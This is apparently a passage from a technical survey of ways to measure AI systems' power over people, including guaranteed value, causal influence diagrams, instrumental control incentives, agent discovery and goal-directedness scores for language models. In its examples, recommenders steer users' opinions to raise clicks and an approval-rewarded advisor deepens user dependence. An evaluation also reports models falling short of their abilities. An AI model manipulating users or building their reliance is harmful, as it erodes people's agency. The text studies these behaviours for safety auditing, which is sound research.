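Oberman proves that a person's guaranteed value never rises as the advisor's influence ε grows, whatever the person values. The proof relies on the fact that a more influential advisor can imitate a less influential one. For example, an advisor with an influence of 0.3 can send the messages of an advisor with an influence of 0.2 two-thirds of the time, and otherwise recommend whatever the person was going to do anyway. The person then behaves exactly as they would with the less influential advisor, so the more influential advisor can do at least as much harm.

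This requires an assumption Oberman calls Echo: for any action the person could take, some mixture of messages can recommend it and produce the same results. Without Echo, more reliance could help the person guarantee more. For example, if a navigation device can send only one message, a route better than any the driver could find alone, the driver can guarantee more by following it more often. Echo is realistic for a chatbot, which can send almost any text, but not for a device with a short list of safe messages.

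The proof also assumes that when people don't follow the advice, they ignore it completely. Real people often do something in between. A driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who can use messages in this way can guarantee at least as much as someone who can't, so his measure may overstate the loss for people who can. Whether the guarantee for these people also falls steadily as ε grows is an open question. Both kinds of people can guarantee the same amount at the extremes, since messages have no effect when ε is 0 and the person's own plan has no effect when ε is 1.

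The loose limit on losses that Oberman derives from total variation distance applies here too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee falls short of what the person could get alone by at most ε/(1 − γ)². With a discount factor of 0.9 and an ε of 0.1, this limit equals the most total discounted reward the person could get, although the actual loss in the lamp example is only a tenth of the limit.

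### A kind advisor and a hostile one

In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task they value at 1 and an easy one they value at 0. They always choose the hard task when left alone, and a benevolent advisor always recommends it. The person's realised value therefore stays at 1 per round however much they rely on the advisor, but their guaranteed value falls to 1 − ε. Oberman writes, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee", because the person could not resist if the advisor stopped being kind.

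He relates this to the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. On that view, people who live at the mercy of someone else are unfree even if that person never interferes.

The lamp shows how differently individual power treats the same situation. Suppose the person follows advice a fifth of the time and tells the advisor their plan in advance:

| What the advisor recommends | Chance of light, if wanted | Chance of darkness, if wanted | Individual power | Guaranteed chance of the wanted state |
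|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own plan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Always light | 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| The opposite of the plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

Individual power depends on what the advisor actually does, so it differs between the helpful advisor and the hostile one, and would change as soon as a software update replaced one with the other. The guarantee is the same in every row because it depends on the person's reliance and on the messages the advisor could send. It would be 0.8 even if a random text generator produced the messages. A falling guarantee therefore shows that a person has become vulnerable, but not that anyone is steering them.

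The guarantee does not depend on whether the advisor is benevolent. This is partly an advantage for a safety case, since nobody has to establish what the advisor wants, but it also makes the measure a poor guide to whether advice is worth taking. A patient who follows a good doctor's instructions loses guaranteed value in the same way as one who follows a fraudster's. Oberman's index of disempowerment therefore includes a credit for benevolence. The index takes how far the world has already moved to the person's disadvantage, adds the guarantee they have lost since then, and subtracts whatever the advisor's actual behaviour gives them above the worst case. For the benevolent advisor, the loss of ε per round and the credit of ε cancel, so the index is 0. The guarantee needs to be reported separately because the index alone does not show the person's vulnerability.

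In the model, an advisor rewarded for the user's approval can also have a motive to build reliance. If users who already defer to it rate the same answers more highly, it can gain more approval by sending slightly less useful messages that deepen their dependence. In one of Oberman's examples, this strategy increases the advisor's reward in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

### Power in groups

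To compare situations in which some people gain power and others lose it, Heitzig and Potham combine individual scores using a formula that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. At one setting of its inequality parameter, if two people have 1 bit of power each and one falls to 0, no increase in the other's power can make up for the loss. This weighting is a moral choice about distribution, which their axioms make explicit.

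*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report by Moon and Boudreaux (2026), measures collective power through decisive coalitions, the groups able to settle a decision. It proposes tracking which coalitions are decisive, how small they can be, and how many of their members are human. The model ends with a single smallest coalition that decides everything. Like guaranteed value, these measures concern who could settle an outcome, and people can lose that ability to AI systems that never sought it.

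### Choosing the goals

Individual power treats all listed goals alike, so the score depends heavily on how many goals are listed. Suppose the list contains sixteen pictures for a phone's home screen and two jobs. Someone who can have any of the pictures but neither job has 4 bits of power, while someone who can have either job but none of the pictures has 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others distorts the score and allows manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot rewarded for individual power could exploit the choice of goals.

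One remedy, which Heitzig and Potham suggest as a possible extension, is to weight the goals by how likely people are to have them, but this brings back the distribution over goals that Oberman's first condition excludes. They also consider making every state of the world a goal, so that the analyst wouldn't have to list goals. But then each arrangement of the seven toggles would be a goal, and useless options would increase individual power, which was supposed to exclude them. The measure would also still depend on the analyst's choice of how to describe the world, since a more detailed description contains more states.

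Guaranteed value avoids the list by using the person's own values. In theory, Oberman's measure is a family of guarantees, one for every possible set of values, and his result about reliance holds for all of them. But to get a single number, someone has to specify what the person wants. Oberman uses the values the person had before meeting the advisor. His model leaves out the possibility that the advisor changes those values. An advisor that persuaded people to want the easy task would be exercising another kind of power.

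### Predicting what people would do

Both approaches need a model of the person, and for individual power the model must cover goals the person has never pursued. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating behaviour as a mixture of habit and imperfect planning, with an adjustable level of rationality. An analyst who assumed that the menu user above never made mistakes would calculate the user's power with a hundred items as 6.64 bits instead of −0.25. Likewise, the chain from individual power to revelation holds for the modelled person, but for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

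Designers may also choose the model for reasons other than accuracy. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham assume that a person plans for the worst action the robot has not ruled out, but they calculate the score from what the robot will actually do. They say this assumption is not meant to be realistic. It is meant to give the robot a reason to make binding promises, since each promise lets the person stop planning for a bad possibility and so improves their chances. This may be a sensible way to design a robot, but an auditor who used the same score to measure people's power would be relying on a model of their behaviour that was chosen for another purpose.

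Guaranteed value needs a less detailed model because it calculates the person's best plan and assumes the worst-case behaviour from the advisor. It still assumes that the person can find and carry out that plan, and it depends heavily on ε. Oberman treats ε as one number, but people may trust the same assistant with spelling and not with medicine. He also holds people's unassisted ability constant, so the measure overstates what they can secure once their skills have faded.

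## Causal influence diagrams: separating side effects from means

Individual power and guaranteed value measure what people can achieve alongside an AI system, whatever the system's goal is. Whether the system has a reason to change a particular outcome depends on how that outcome relates to its goal. A causal influence diagram maps such relationships.

### Decision, chance and utility nodes

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the system's choices, utility nodes are the quantities it is supposed to maximise, and chance nodes are everything else in the model. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. No arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the system can observe that variable before it chooses.

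Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues used them to predict what a machine learning system will do after training on a given objective. They also required every arrow to stand for a causal link, which ordinary influence diagrams do not. Researchers still use the diagrams, for example to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows (*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, 2026).

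A structural causal influence model adds a function to the diagram for every chance and utility node, as in a structural causal model. A decision node gets its function only when someone chooses a policy. In the example of the lamp on the stairs, W and L keep their earlier functions, and the keeper and the copier each choose D after seeing W. The example now also has a utility U, which equals L for the keeper. For the copier, U is 1 if W and D agree and 0 otherwise.

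Both devices' diagrams have arrows from W to D and from both switches to the lamp. The keeper's diagram also has an arrow from the lamp to utility. In the copier's diagram, the arrows into utility come from the two switches, and no arrow leaves the lamp.

### Value of control and responsiveness

A variable X has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by setting X directly. In symbols, the condition is

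max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U_g]

where π is the agent's policy and g is a new function for X, which the agent may also choose. The man who waters his lawn would benefit from controlling the weather, so the weather has positive value of control for him.

He can't change the weather, though, so we learn little from this about what he will do. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program had no way to make that happen. Value of control therefore overstates the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour.

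An analyst also has to check whether the decision can affect X. Let X_d be the value X would take if the decision were d. If X is the weather, then X_d = X for every d, because the weather would be the same whether or not the man turned on his sprinkler.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues combine the two ideas in a nested counterfactual, written U_{X_d}. An analyst can calculate it in three steps:

1. Work out what happens when the agent follows its policy.
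2. Keep the noise the same, and work out what X would have been if the decision had been d.
3. Set X to that value, leave the agent's actual decision in place everywhere else, and recalculate utility.

Suppose a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides not to put a lecture online. Putting it online would change attendance and could also affect the results in other ways. The nested counterfactual is the test result if the lecture stayed offline but attendance was what it would have been with the lecture online. In a post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through a variable X (here, attendance) and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the copy that works through X changes the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

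### The definition, applied to the lamp

Carey and colleagues write out the definition in full. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is an observation o with a probability above zero and an alternative decision d such that

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

The condition must hold for every optimal policy because an agent that could do equally well without affecting its utility through X would not need to control X.

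Suppose the keeper sees that W is 0. The keeper sets D to 1, the lamp is lit, and the keeper's utility is 1. If the alternative decision, D = 0, took effect only through the lamp, the lamp would be dark and the keeper's utility would be 0. The keeper therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the lamp.

When the copier sees W at 0, it sets D to 0 and gets a utility of 1 because the switches match. If D = 1 took effect only through the lamp, the lamp would light up, but the switches would still match and the utility would still be 1. The same is true when W is 1. Moving the copier's switch always reverses the lamp, but the copier has no incentive to control the lamp, so the darkness is a side effect.

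Everitt, Carey and colleagues call the new concept a refinement of value of control. This is true of diagrams, since any diagram that allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable also allows positive value of control. In a particular model, though, either can occur without the other. The keeper has an instrumental control incentive on the lamp, but it already gets the maximum utility, so it would gain nothing from setting the lamp directly and its value of control is 0. Now take a device that can't observe W and whose utility is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 otherwise. Its average utility is ½, and setting the lamp directly would raise this to 1, so its value of control is ½. But it has no instrumental control incentive on the lamp, because the lamp is lit half the time whichever position of D takes effect through it.

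### Checking for a path

Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X or ends at X. The keeper's diagram has such a path through the lamp, D → L → U, but the copier's does not, because no arrow leaves the lamp.

The proof that no path means no incentive is short. If there is no path from the decision through X to utility, at least one of two links must be missing:

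- **The decision has no path to X.** Then changing the decision cannot change X, so X_d = X.
- **X has no path to utility.** Then setting X to any value leaves utility the same.

In both cases U_{X_d} = U for every possible value of the noise, so the two averages in the definition are equal. To prove the converse, Everitt, Carey and colleagues take any diagram with the path and construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. The best decision, 1, then gives a utility of 1, while passing a 0 through X gives a utility of 0.

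The short half of the proof holds for any policy, not only an optimal one. If the diagram is correct and has no path through X, even a badly trained system cannot gain utility by changing X.

### The recommender and its users' opinions

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses a series of posts to show a user. Its designers want the posts to suit the user's interests and get clicks, but they don't want the system to manipulate the user's opinions to make clicks easier to predict. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect the clicks. If the system's utility is the number of clicks, there is a path from posts through opinions to utility, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions.

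Suppose a moderate user clicks on 50% of calm posts and 30% of provocative ones. Provocative posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 70% of them. A system rewarded for actual clicks will show provocative posts. If the user saw the same provocative posts but stayed moderate, as they would have after seeing calm posts, the click rate would fall from 70% to 30%. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions, and the anger here is a means to more clicks.

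Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The user's new opinions then have no effect on the reward. With the numbers above, the predicted click rate would be 50% for calm posts and 30% for provocative ones, so the system would choose the calm posts.

The proposal works only if the prediction concerns the original user. If the model learned from people who had already seen a run of provocative posts, its predictions would include the effect the designers wanted to exclude. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), uses a different reward, the clicks the user would have given after seeing inert posts that changed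 nobody's opinions. Designers can't observe those clicks directly, but Carey notes that they can estimate them under some assumptions about how opinions change.

The posts can still change opinions even if the prediction is perfect. Suppose the moderate user clicks on 60% of provocative posts instead of 30%. Provocative posts now have the higher predicted click rate, so the system shows them. The user becomes just as angry as before, although the anger is now a side effect because it no longer contributes to the reward.

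### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis introduces impact incentives, which cover side effects as well as means. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy changes X by more than some threshold, on average, compared with a baseline policy. The analyst chooses the baseline, the threshold and the distance measure. A diagram allows an impact incentive on X whenever X and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if X does not lie between the decision and a utility node. The utility node is necessary because, if the decision could not affect utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline.

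In the stairs example, let the baseline be a switch left at 0. The keeper's best policy changes the lamp in the half of rounds when W is 0, and the copier's best policy changes it in the half when W is 1. Both therefore have an impact incentive on the lamp for any threshold below ½. The stuck device and the flipper have no reward of their own, so the table assumes that they want light.

| Device | Value of control over the lamp | Instrumental control incentive on the lamp | Impact incentive on the lamp |
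|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | ½ | No | No |
| Flipper | ½ | No | No |
| Keeper | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Copier | 0 | No | Yes |

The flipper changes the lamp as often as the keeper does, but its goal doesn't require this, since it would do equally well by leaving its switch at 0. An impact incentive is narrower than causal influence because it covers only changes that an agent can't avoid when it pursues its goal as well as possible.

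*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a similarly broad concept for systems that might change what people want. Unlike most earlier work, it counts accidental side effects as incentives for influence. The broader concept seems more useful for someone whose preferences a system might change, since the change can be harmful whether or not it helps the system.

A designer can discourage such effects by penalising the system for moving X away from its baseline value. Carey points out that this gives the system an instrumental control incentive on X, because X now affects its utility. Suppose the copier still gets 1 for a match but loses 0.5 whenever the lamp differs from its baseline state. Its best policy is still to copy W, since a match with the penalty is worth 0.5 and a mismatch without it is worth 0. But the lamp's state now affects the copier's utility,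 and with a penalty above 1, the copier would leave its switch at 0 in every round to keep the lamp at its baseline.

This kind of impact is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same round both with and without the system. Carey suggests instead comparing probability distributions, which an experimenter can estimate from separate trials. Like the comparison of average click rates in the search experiment, this could miss effects that cancel out.

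### Path-specific objectives

The reward for predicted clicks is an example of a more general method. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are one example. People don't want to specify which beliefs a recommender should promote, so they would rather it had no reason to change them.

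A path-specific objective scores an action a as

U with action a, and with Z at the value it would have had under a default action

where Z is the delicate part. The test for an instrumental control incentive passes a changed decision to utility only through X. A path-specific objective does the opposite and passes the action to utility by every route except the ones through Z. If the designers of the keeper treated the lamp as delicate, the keeper would have no reason to prefer either position of its switch, because its whole reward depends on the lamp.

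Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives a reward of 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary agent does this and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still blocking the short route, so it gains nothing by barging and takes the long route.

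If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that took a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident and then used the opening. Its average reward was 1.43, which fell to 0.9 when they subtracted 11 for each time the agent barged, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent. They often consider this flexibility in using openings desirable, since the agent adapts to its circumstances without deliberately creating them.

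They then tested the method on simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but allowed the systems to build loyalty. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have changed by default:

- simulating a recommender that chose articles at random
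- assuming that each user's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step
- keeping preferences fixed at their starting values

Preferences changed more slowly under all three than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But they still changed substantially. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed people the same topics more often.

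Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that unintended effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives use as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove stability, and their simulated users were not stable.

Carey suggests a path-specific objective for designers who want to prevent deliberate manipulation but are happy for users to discover new interests. A penalty on impact suits designers who want the system to keep something close to a known baseline, for example by protecting users from extremist content that other people have posted, which means they want the system to have an instrumental control incentive.

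### What a path does not establish

A path through X shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists. The device whose goal is light and that doesn't observe W has the path D → L → U but no instrumental control incentive, because the effects of its switch cancel on average. Carey says it is still unknown how often the incentive is present when the diagram allows it.

A path also does not show how strong an incentive is. A device that wants light has an incentive even on the lamp with the loose wire, because passing D = 0 through the lamp would lower its utility, though only from 0.6 to 0.5. The incentive concerns the device's motive, so it does not show that the device can bring about the outcome it wants.

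The definition can also detect an effect that works against the agent's goal. Suppose the copier gets 1 for a match but loses 0.3 whenever the lamp is dark. It still copies W, because a match with the lamp dark gives it 0.7 and a mismatch with the lamp lit gives it 0. If moving D to its other position affected only the lamp, the lamp would be lit, the switches would still match, and utility would rise to 1. The two averages in the definition differ, so the copier has an instrumental control incentive on the lamp, even though the darkness only lowers its utility and is not a means to a match. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a stricter concept, intention, which depends on the agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

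These incentives are also properties of the decision problem, not of the system that faces it. If someone gave the flipper a sensor for W and a reward for light, the problem would contain an instrumental control incentive on the lamp, even if the flipper ignored the sensor and kept tossing its coin. To infer behaviour from the incentive, we must assume the system is close to optimal.

The most serious limit for an auditor is that someone must already know the system's goal, as with the own-goal variant of attainable utility preservation. The diagrams distinguish the keeper from the copier only because the analyst drew different arrows into the utility node. If training has given a system a goal other than its official reward, a diagram that uses the official reward could miss an incentive the system has.

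Even when the analyst knows how a system works, whether an effect counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how much of the system they treat as the agent. Carey's example is Q-learning, in which a system learns to predict the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest prediction. If the agent is the whole system and its utility is the real reward, it can have an incentive to control the next state of the world. If the agent is only the part that picks the action, its effect on the next state counts as a side effect, because the prediction depends only on the current state and the action.

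This could happen with the keeper too. Suppose it contained a predictor that had learned how W and D affect the light, and a chooser that picked the position with the higher prediction. If we treated the prediction as the chooser's utility, the chooser would have no path through the lamp and would look like the copier, although the device would still light the lamp in every round. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a missing path if the utility node is a prediction that the system learned from the real outcome. Identifying a system's decisions and goals from experiments is a separate problem.

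### Several decisions and several agents

When an agent makes more than one decision, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock with the code 9, 9. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, it has an incentive to control the second. That incentive disappears if the first digit is set to 8, because the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is. Carey therefore defines separate versions of each incentive, depending on whether it is present for all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy or at least one policy. A simple way to rule out every version at once is to treat all decisions except one as chance nodes and check that the diagram still has no suitable path.

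*MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to a training method that scores each action only by its immediate reward and an approval score. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has an instrumental control incentive on the states and rewards of the current step and all later steps. Under *MONA*'s method, it has this incentive only on those of the current step. The action may still affect later states, but those effects can't bring the agent any extra reward.

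*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) extends structural causal influence models to decisions that recur over time. Analysts can use its framework to join small models into larger ones, limit which choices are available in each situation, and represent how an agent forms its memories. So far, the framework covers only one agent.

Other agents complicate the analysis because they may respond to a change that the analyst wants to treat as isolated. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) explains that an ordinary influence diagram contains only one decision-maker. A multi-agent influence diagram also models an adversary's choices as strategic decisions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that more information can then leave an agent worse off, since an adversary who knows the agent has it may become more cautious. *Characterising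 Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) gives a complete account of the possible interventions in such models, a step towards defining incentives for them.

Carey's thesis leaves the full analysis of incentives with several agents to future work, which Carey expects to change the results in both directions. A rival who plays strategically behaves in fewer ways than an arbitrary chance node could, so a criterion for several agents should rule out some incentives that the present one allows. But a rival who can observe an agent's policy may respond to it through routes missing from the original diagram, which could create incentives that the present criterion rules out.

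## Adaptation and intention: whether a system steers for its own ends

A causal influence diagram can separate means from side effects only after someone has specified the system's goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead infers the goal from experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

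### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The mouse's chances of finding it are

- heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
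- heading left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. A small change might not affect the mouse's choice. If the cheese were on the right 60% of the time, heading right would still be better, by 0.55 to 0.45. An experimenter who tried only small changes could wrongly conclude that the mouse did not care about cheese.

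The mouse must also be able to learn about the change. To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for finding cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mechanism for the mouse's decision is its policy.

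This allows two kinds of intervention. An object-level intervention sets an ordinary variable after the policy is fixed, as when someone picks the mouse up and puts it in the left square, so the mouse has no chance to adapt. A mechanism intervention changes how a variable behaves in every round, so the mouse can learn from earlier rounds. The experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour settles and then records the new policy. Object-level interventions are enough to measure causal influence, but evidence of an aim comes from mechanism interventions.

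### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The discovery procedure starts without knowing which variables are decisions or goals:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, which may be ordinary variables or mechanisms. Change one of them and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
2. Take each arrow that runs from one mechanism to another, such as the arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy. Disconnect the first mechanism's ordinary variable from everything it affects, and let the system learn about this. If the policy still responds, the system may value that variable for its own sake.
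3. Disconnect the decision from everything it affects. If the policy still responds, the response has nothing to do with the decision's consequences, so the arrow doesn't count as evidence of a goal.

Kenton and colleagues call the arrows that pass steps 2 and 3 "terminal". A second algorithm labels the variable at the responding end of a terminal arrow a decision and the variable at the other end a utility. Variables joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A third algorithm works in reverse, taking a finished diagram and predicting which changes a policy should respond to, so an analyst can test an assumed diagram.

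The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese. If the mouse found cheese equally often wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to the ice, so its position is only a means. Its response to the cheese passes both steps, so finding cheese is the goal.

### Rewiring the lamp

On the stairs, the mechanism to change is the wiring. If an electrician rewires the lamp so that it is lit when the switches match, the results depend on whether the devices can learn again from their rewards:

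| Device | Lamp before | Lamp after, with the old rule | Lamp after relearning | Does the rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Lit when W is 1 | Lit when W is 0 | Lit when W is 0 | No |
| Flipper | Lit half the time | Lit half the time | Lit half the time | No |
| Keeper | Always lit | Always dark | Always lit | Yes, to copying W |
| Copier | Always dark | Always lit | Always lit | No |

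Only the keeper changes its rule after the rewiring. This separates it from the copier without specifying either one's goal in advance, which neither the diagrams nor the own-goal variant of attainable utility preservation could do. The same test would also identify a device that really was rewarded for darkness. Such a device would match the copier in every round before the rewiring, but afterwards it would learn to oppose W, and the lamp would stay dark.

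Relearning is essential. With its old rule, the keeper puts the lamp out, and it looks as indifferent to light as the copier does.

A device could also change its rule for reasons unrelated to the lamp, perhaps because the electrician always moves a jumper inside it when changing the wiring. Step 3 guards against this by having the electrician wire the lamp permanently on, and then permanently off, so that the switch no longer affects it. A device that acts for the sake of the lamp has no reason to change its rule between these two cases, but one governed by the jumper might follow different rules.

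When the model includes only W, D and the lamp, the copier appears to have no goal. Its goal appears once the model includes its reward signal. If someone altered that signal to reward a mismatch with W, the copier would learn to produce one. Adding a reward signal also changes the result for the keeper, because the lamp becomes a means to the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the analyst includes.

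### Rocks, thermostats and frozen policies

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails the adaptation test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who scored it only on results might still take it for a water-stopping agent, since it stops water very well.

A thermostat also fails, although it passes Powers's test for a controlled variable. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The finished policy is frozen and generally won't adapt, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different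 policy.

They regard this as an insight into simple agents, which get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. It also affects whose ends a system serves. If a plumber picked the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber together pass the test, but the end is the plumber's. Almost any useful object has a purpose if its creation process is included, but an auditor who leaves that process out could approve a dangerous system whose aim was built in by training. An auditor should therefore report what did the adapting and when. If a keeper's rule changes only when its manufacturer retrains it, any evidence of an aim is about the manufacturer and the training process. If the installed device changes its own rule, there is a better case that the device steers.

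Language models do not clearly fit either category. Their weights are usually fixed during use, but they can respond to new facts in a prompt, so a trained model may adapt within a conversation. The goal it adapts to serve may still come from its training or the user's instructions.

### Where the algorithms fail

The algorithms are guaranteed to find the right diagram only under strong assumptions. Every agent must learn about each change and respond optimally, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Each connected group of decisions and utilities must also belong to a single agent.

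Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which this last assumption fails. In the first, a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, so the algorithm merges them into one agent. In the second, one agent's decision affects another agent's utility but not its own. The first agent's utility depends instead on the other agent's decision, and the algorithm wrongly classifies both the first agent's decision and its utility as chance events.

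The experiments can still correct diagrams that look reasonable. In an actor-critic system, a "critic" predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. Someone who drew only the critic as an agent would conclude that the system had no incentive to influence the world, the same mistake as with the keeper split into a predictor and a chooser. The discovery procedure finds that the critic's predictions respond to changes in how the world works and that the actor's choices respond to the critic, so it identifies both as agents. The analyst then has to examine their combined influence.

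Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks. If its predictions come from data on past users, its policy responds to how posts change people's opinions. This suggests that the recommender is steering those opinions, even though the original diagram shows no incentive to do so.

### Goal-directedness as successful prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes or no of the adaptation test with a number. They start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system as far as doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with k options, and in bits, it is

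MEG(π) = max over π′ of the average under π of [ log₂ π′(D | observation) − log₂(1/k) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy and π′ is a model of how something pursuing the proposed goal would behave. For every level of success, the set of models includes the most random policy that achieves it. In these models, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). Behaviour is random when β is 0, pursues the goal almost perfectly when β is large and positive, and works against the goal when β is negative. The score is how much better the best model predicts the system's actions than random guessing does.

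In their example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse gives that choice a probability of 80%, and its predictions beat random guessing by 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always avoided it would score the same, because such reliable avoidance is just as unlikely to be an accident.

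In a fixed environment, the copier gets the full bit of MEG for the goal "keep the lamp dark", because that goal predicts its switch perfectly. By this measure, the copier wants darkness. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark behaviour that works against a goal, but this would not help here, since the copier is perfect at producing darkness. They suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from ones that correlate with them, and leave this to future work.

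For the lamp, the calculation is easy. Suppose the devices relearn after the rewiring, and the analyst combines equal numbers of rounds from both wirings and looks for one goal that predicts all of them:

| Goal, and rounds included | Keeper | Copier |
|---|---|---|
| A particular lamp state, original wiring | 1 | 1 |
| Matching or opposing W, original wiring | 1 | 1 |
| A particular lamp state, both wirings | 1 | 0 |
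| Matching or opposing W, both wirings | 0 | 1 |

The copier makes the lamp dark in half of the combined rounds and lit in the rest, so no preference about the lamp predicts its behaviour better than chance. The stuck device and the flipper score 0 in every row.

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without the wind blowing it off a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made the policy more random, but it also fell when they made the task easier. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square and 16.8 when it was three squares. More policies succeed when the goal region is larger, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. A low score can therefore result from an easy goal, even if the system isn't pursuing that goal weakly.

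The choice of variables matters as much here as it does for the discovery algorithms. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. If the analyst leaves out the variable that the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

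### Whether models try their hardest

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that many measures confuse willingness with ability. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has towards a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

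A score of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model has to stack the two tallest blocks from a set. Random pairs average 15 cm, and the model can measure well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5.

The researchers estimated what a model could do by testing each part of a task separately. In one test, the model only had to report a block's height. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, with an error of about 10% each time. The researchers then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build the towers despite random errors and distracting text, or do all of this together.

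The evaluation covered eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, using three to five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, particularly when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before continuing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but did not make it fully goal-directed.

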